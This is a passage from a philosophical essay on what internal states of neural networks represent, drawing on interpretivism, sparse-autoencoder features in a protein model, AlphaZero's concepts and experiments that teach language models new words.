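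This is a good answer to Alex, but it rules out too little for a theory of reference. "Fly" and "food" can both help us assess how well a frog is doing, so the purpose of content does not determine which is correct. Cappelen and Dever's examples show only that alien contents are possible. AlphaZero's concepts may be the closest real case, and they are only mildly alien. They seem to sort plans in a game that people also play, so we at least know that we are looking for something like a predicate.

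### The best interpretation

Another response is interpretivism, which Lederman and Mahowald call interpretationism. It holds that a state has a certain content because the best interpretation of the whole system gives it that content. Davidson's ideal interpreter tries to interpret speakers as largely rational and largely right about their surroundings. Lewis proposed similar constraints and added a preference for natural properties. Dennett asks whether treating the system as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour.

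On this view, a researcher's label for a state is a hypothesis about the best interpretation. It can be wrong, and it does not fix what the state represents. Interpretivism also allows a state to have content that nobody has a word for, provided that the best interpretation could use concepts people have not yet acquired. Davidson doubted that there could be thoughts we could never translate. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that a creature was sorting things intelligently but find that none of our categories matched its own. They add that Davidson's method requires beliefs, desires or rational action, and that AI systems may have none of these.

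A chess program is one of the easier cases, because we can often predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win and recognises good moves. But this interpretation concerns the program as a whole. We can predict a bishop move by supposing that AlphaZero thinks it is best, and this implies nothing about *v*. To give *v* its own content, an interpreter would have to show that doing so explains something more, such as why AlphaZero treats certain positions alike.

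Egan gives the theorist a larger role. In her view, a computational theory describes the physical states of a mechanism and the mathematical function it computes. Ordinary contents such as "edge" or "fly" belong to a gloss, an informal commentary that connects the calculations with the ability the theorist wants to explain. So two scientists asking different questions can say that the frog's signal represents food, or that it represents something small, dark and moving, and neither has missed a fact about what the signal refers to.

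Researchers' labels do not supply the missing usage. Researchers apply a label to some activations and withhold it from others, correct one another, and defer to databases, but they are using the label and not the activation, as with the label "true" on a probe's output. Zoologists' usage likewise helps fix what "alarm call" means in English but does not make a monkey's cry a warning. Egan could accept this, since she never meant the gloss to give the state a reference of its own. Someone who wants the labels to replace usage has to claim that the state would become wrong about different things if the researchers changed their label. That is hard to believe if the network works the same way and people use it for the same things.

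### When two labels fit

Simon and Zou's feature 7653 illustrates how much a label's success can depend on the researchers' choices. It responds to two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of protein that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never responded outside such a domain in the test set, so its precision for the label "tyrosine recombinase" was perfect. But it responded to only 1.1% of the amino acids inside these domains. If we combine the two figures in the usual way, the label scores about 0.02 out of 1:

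2 × (1 × 0.011) ÷ (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

Simon and Zou preferred to count a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere in it. The feature responded somewhere in every domain, so the score rose to 1. Their choice is sensible, because someone can recognise a cat from its ears alone. But the label "one of these two positions" would also fit the feature's responses very well. Under that label, the feature represents only part of the domain, rather than representing the whole domain and detecting it by that part.

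Conversely, features that detect different things can receive the same label. Three features received the label for the barrel-shaped part of a certain family of receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to those receptors. The other two also responded to barrels in other proteins.

When two labels fit a feature equally well, experiments on how the network uses the feature can sometimes help choose between them. Simon and Zou compared features that respond to the amino acid glycine in general with features that respond to it where it recurs at every third position, as in collagen. In a protein made entirely of such repeats, "glycine" and "glycine in a repeating pattern" would fit equally well. When the researchers strengthened a feature of the second type at one glycine, the model also became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Strengthening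 a feature of the first type affected only the position where they strengthened it. This is a good reason to include the pattern in the second type's label. A similar experiment might show whether feature 7653 helps the model predict amino acids throughout the domain or only near the two positions.

If two labels still fit equally well after every such test, the theories differ on what follows. Lewis could prefer the label that names the more natural property. On a historical theory, the right label names the property that explains why training kept the feature. Dennett would say there may be no deeper fact to find, and Egan would let each researcher use whichever label suits the question. Dennett's and Egan's answers seem right for a choice like "domain" or "part of a domain" if the difference doesn't affect the network's later processing. They are less plausible for "true" and "widely believed",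 because a network that tracks one will eventually behave differently from a network that tracks the other.

### Coining words for a model

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that familiar labels encourage researchers to see human concepts where there are none. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activation correlated well with whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name, such as "sentimentₘ", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

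Researchers have proposed a way to add a new word to a language model. They give the word its own initial vector and put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", pairing each request with a response that has the intended feature. They then adjust only that vector until the model tends to produce such responses.

In one test, the small model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It usually guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. A new word for diversity made its guesses much more varied. Another word was meant to capture Gemma's own notion of a good answer, and the researchers trained it on pairs of answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced ones that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not"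 good ones. The difference is small, but the word never appeared with "not" during training.

In a larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple features of answers. They then asked the model what each word meant, and tested its explanation by using it in the request in place of the word. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each version closed.

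| Feature of the answers | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Another model wrote the longer descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to a questionnaire. They often worked about as well as the new word, but this does not show that they meant the same thing. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, make spelling mistakes, and often reply with a random word. Such replies would score highly as wrong answers, but a confident claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is also a wrong answer, and it has none of these features.

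Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. If models inherit the meanings of English words, "lack" still means lack when a model uses it, but the experiment shows that a word's public meaning can be a poor guide to what the word does inside a model.

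These experiments provide less evidence about existing internal states than the comparison with "sentimentₘ" suggests. In most of them, the researchers decided what the word should do and chose examples to match, so they were teaching the model a word for a human concept. The word for Gemma's notion of a good answer is different, because Gemma's own scores determined the examples. But that word captures a pattern in the scores, which the model might produce without any single state that stands for goodness.

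### What a new name refers to

Suppose chess players call the plans behind one of AlphaZero's vectors "florn" plans. The word's reference depends on how they introduce it, and Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of deferring to a machine. "Florn" could mean *having whatever feature AlphaZero's state picks out*, which makes the machine part of the word's meaning. Or the players could defer to AlphaZero only to fix the meaning, so that if the state picks out property *P*, "florn" simply means *P*. Cappelen and Dever think the first way is easy but gives people only distant access to the concept. The second would make the concept part of human language, but they are unsure whether human deference works with a machine.

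Both kinds of deference work only if the state already refers to something. The players could also introduce the word in ways that do not require this.

| How players introduce "florn" | What it applies to | Must *v* already refer? | Could *v* be wrong about florn plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a word for whatever *v* ranks highly | Any plan that *v* ranks highly | No | No |
| By deferring to AlphaZero's state | Whatever the state refers to | Yes | Yes |
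| By pointing to example plans | Plans of the same kind as the examples | No | Yes |

The last row resembles Putnam's account of "water". The players would supply samples and a standard of sameness, and could later discover that some plans AlphaZero ranks highly are not florn. A community would then have fixed the word's reference with AlphaZero's help, even if *v* never referred to anything. The grandmasters could have done something close to this after studying the puzzles, if they had wanted a word for what they had learned.

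So coining a useful word for a state does not show that the state already had a reference. It had one only if something else had already fixed it, such as the state's function or the best interpretation of the system. For evidence of this, researchers would have to look for mistakes that make sense by the network's own standards, for instance plans that *v* ranks highly but that fail for a reason the other plans in the group do not share.

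People can also start to use the state itself as a sign. If biologists relied on feature 939 to find Nudix boxes, a strong activation would mean that a protein has one, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer means a temperature. The biologists' usage as a community would give the activation a public meaning, which could differ from any content it has inside the network. If a protein contained the familiar sequence but the sequence did not form a real Nudix box, the biologists' sign would be wrong, although the activation might still have served its function of helping the model predict the next hidden amino acid.
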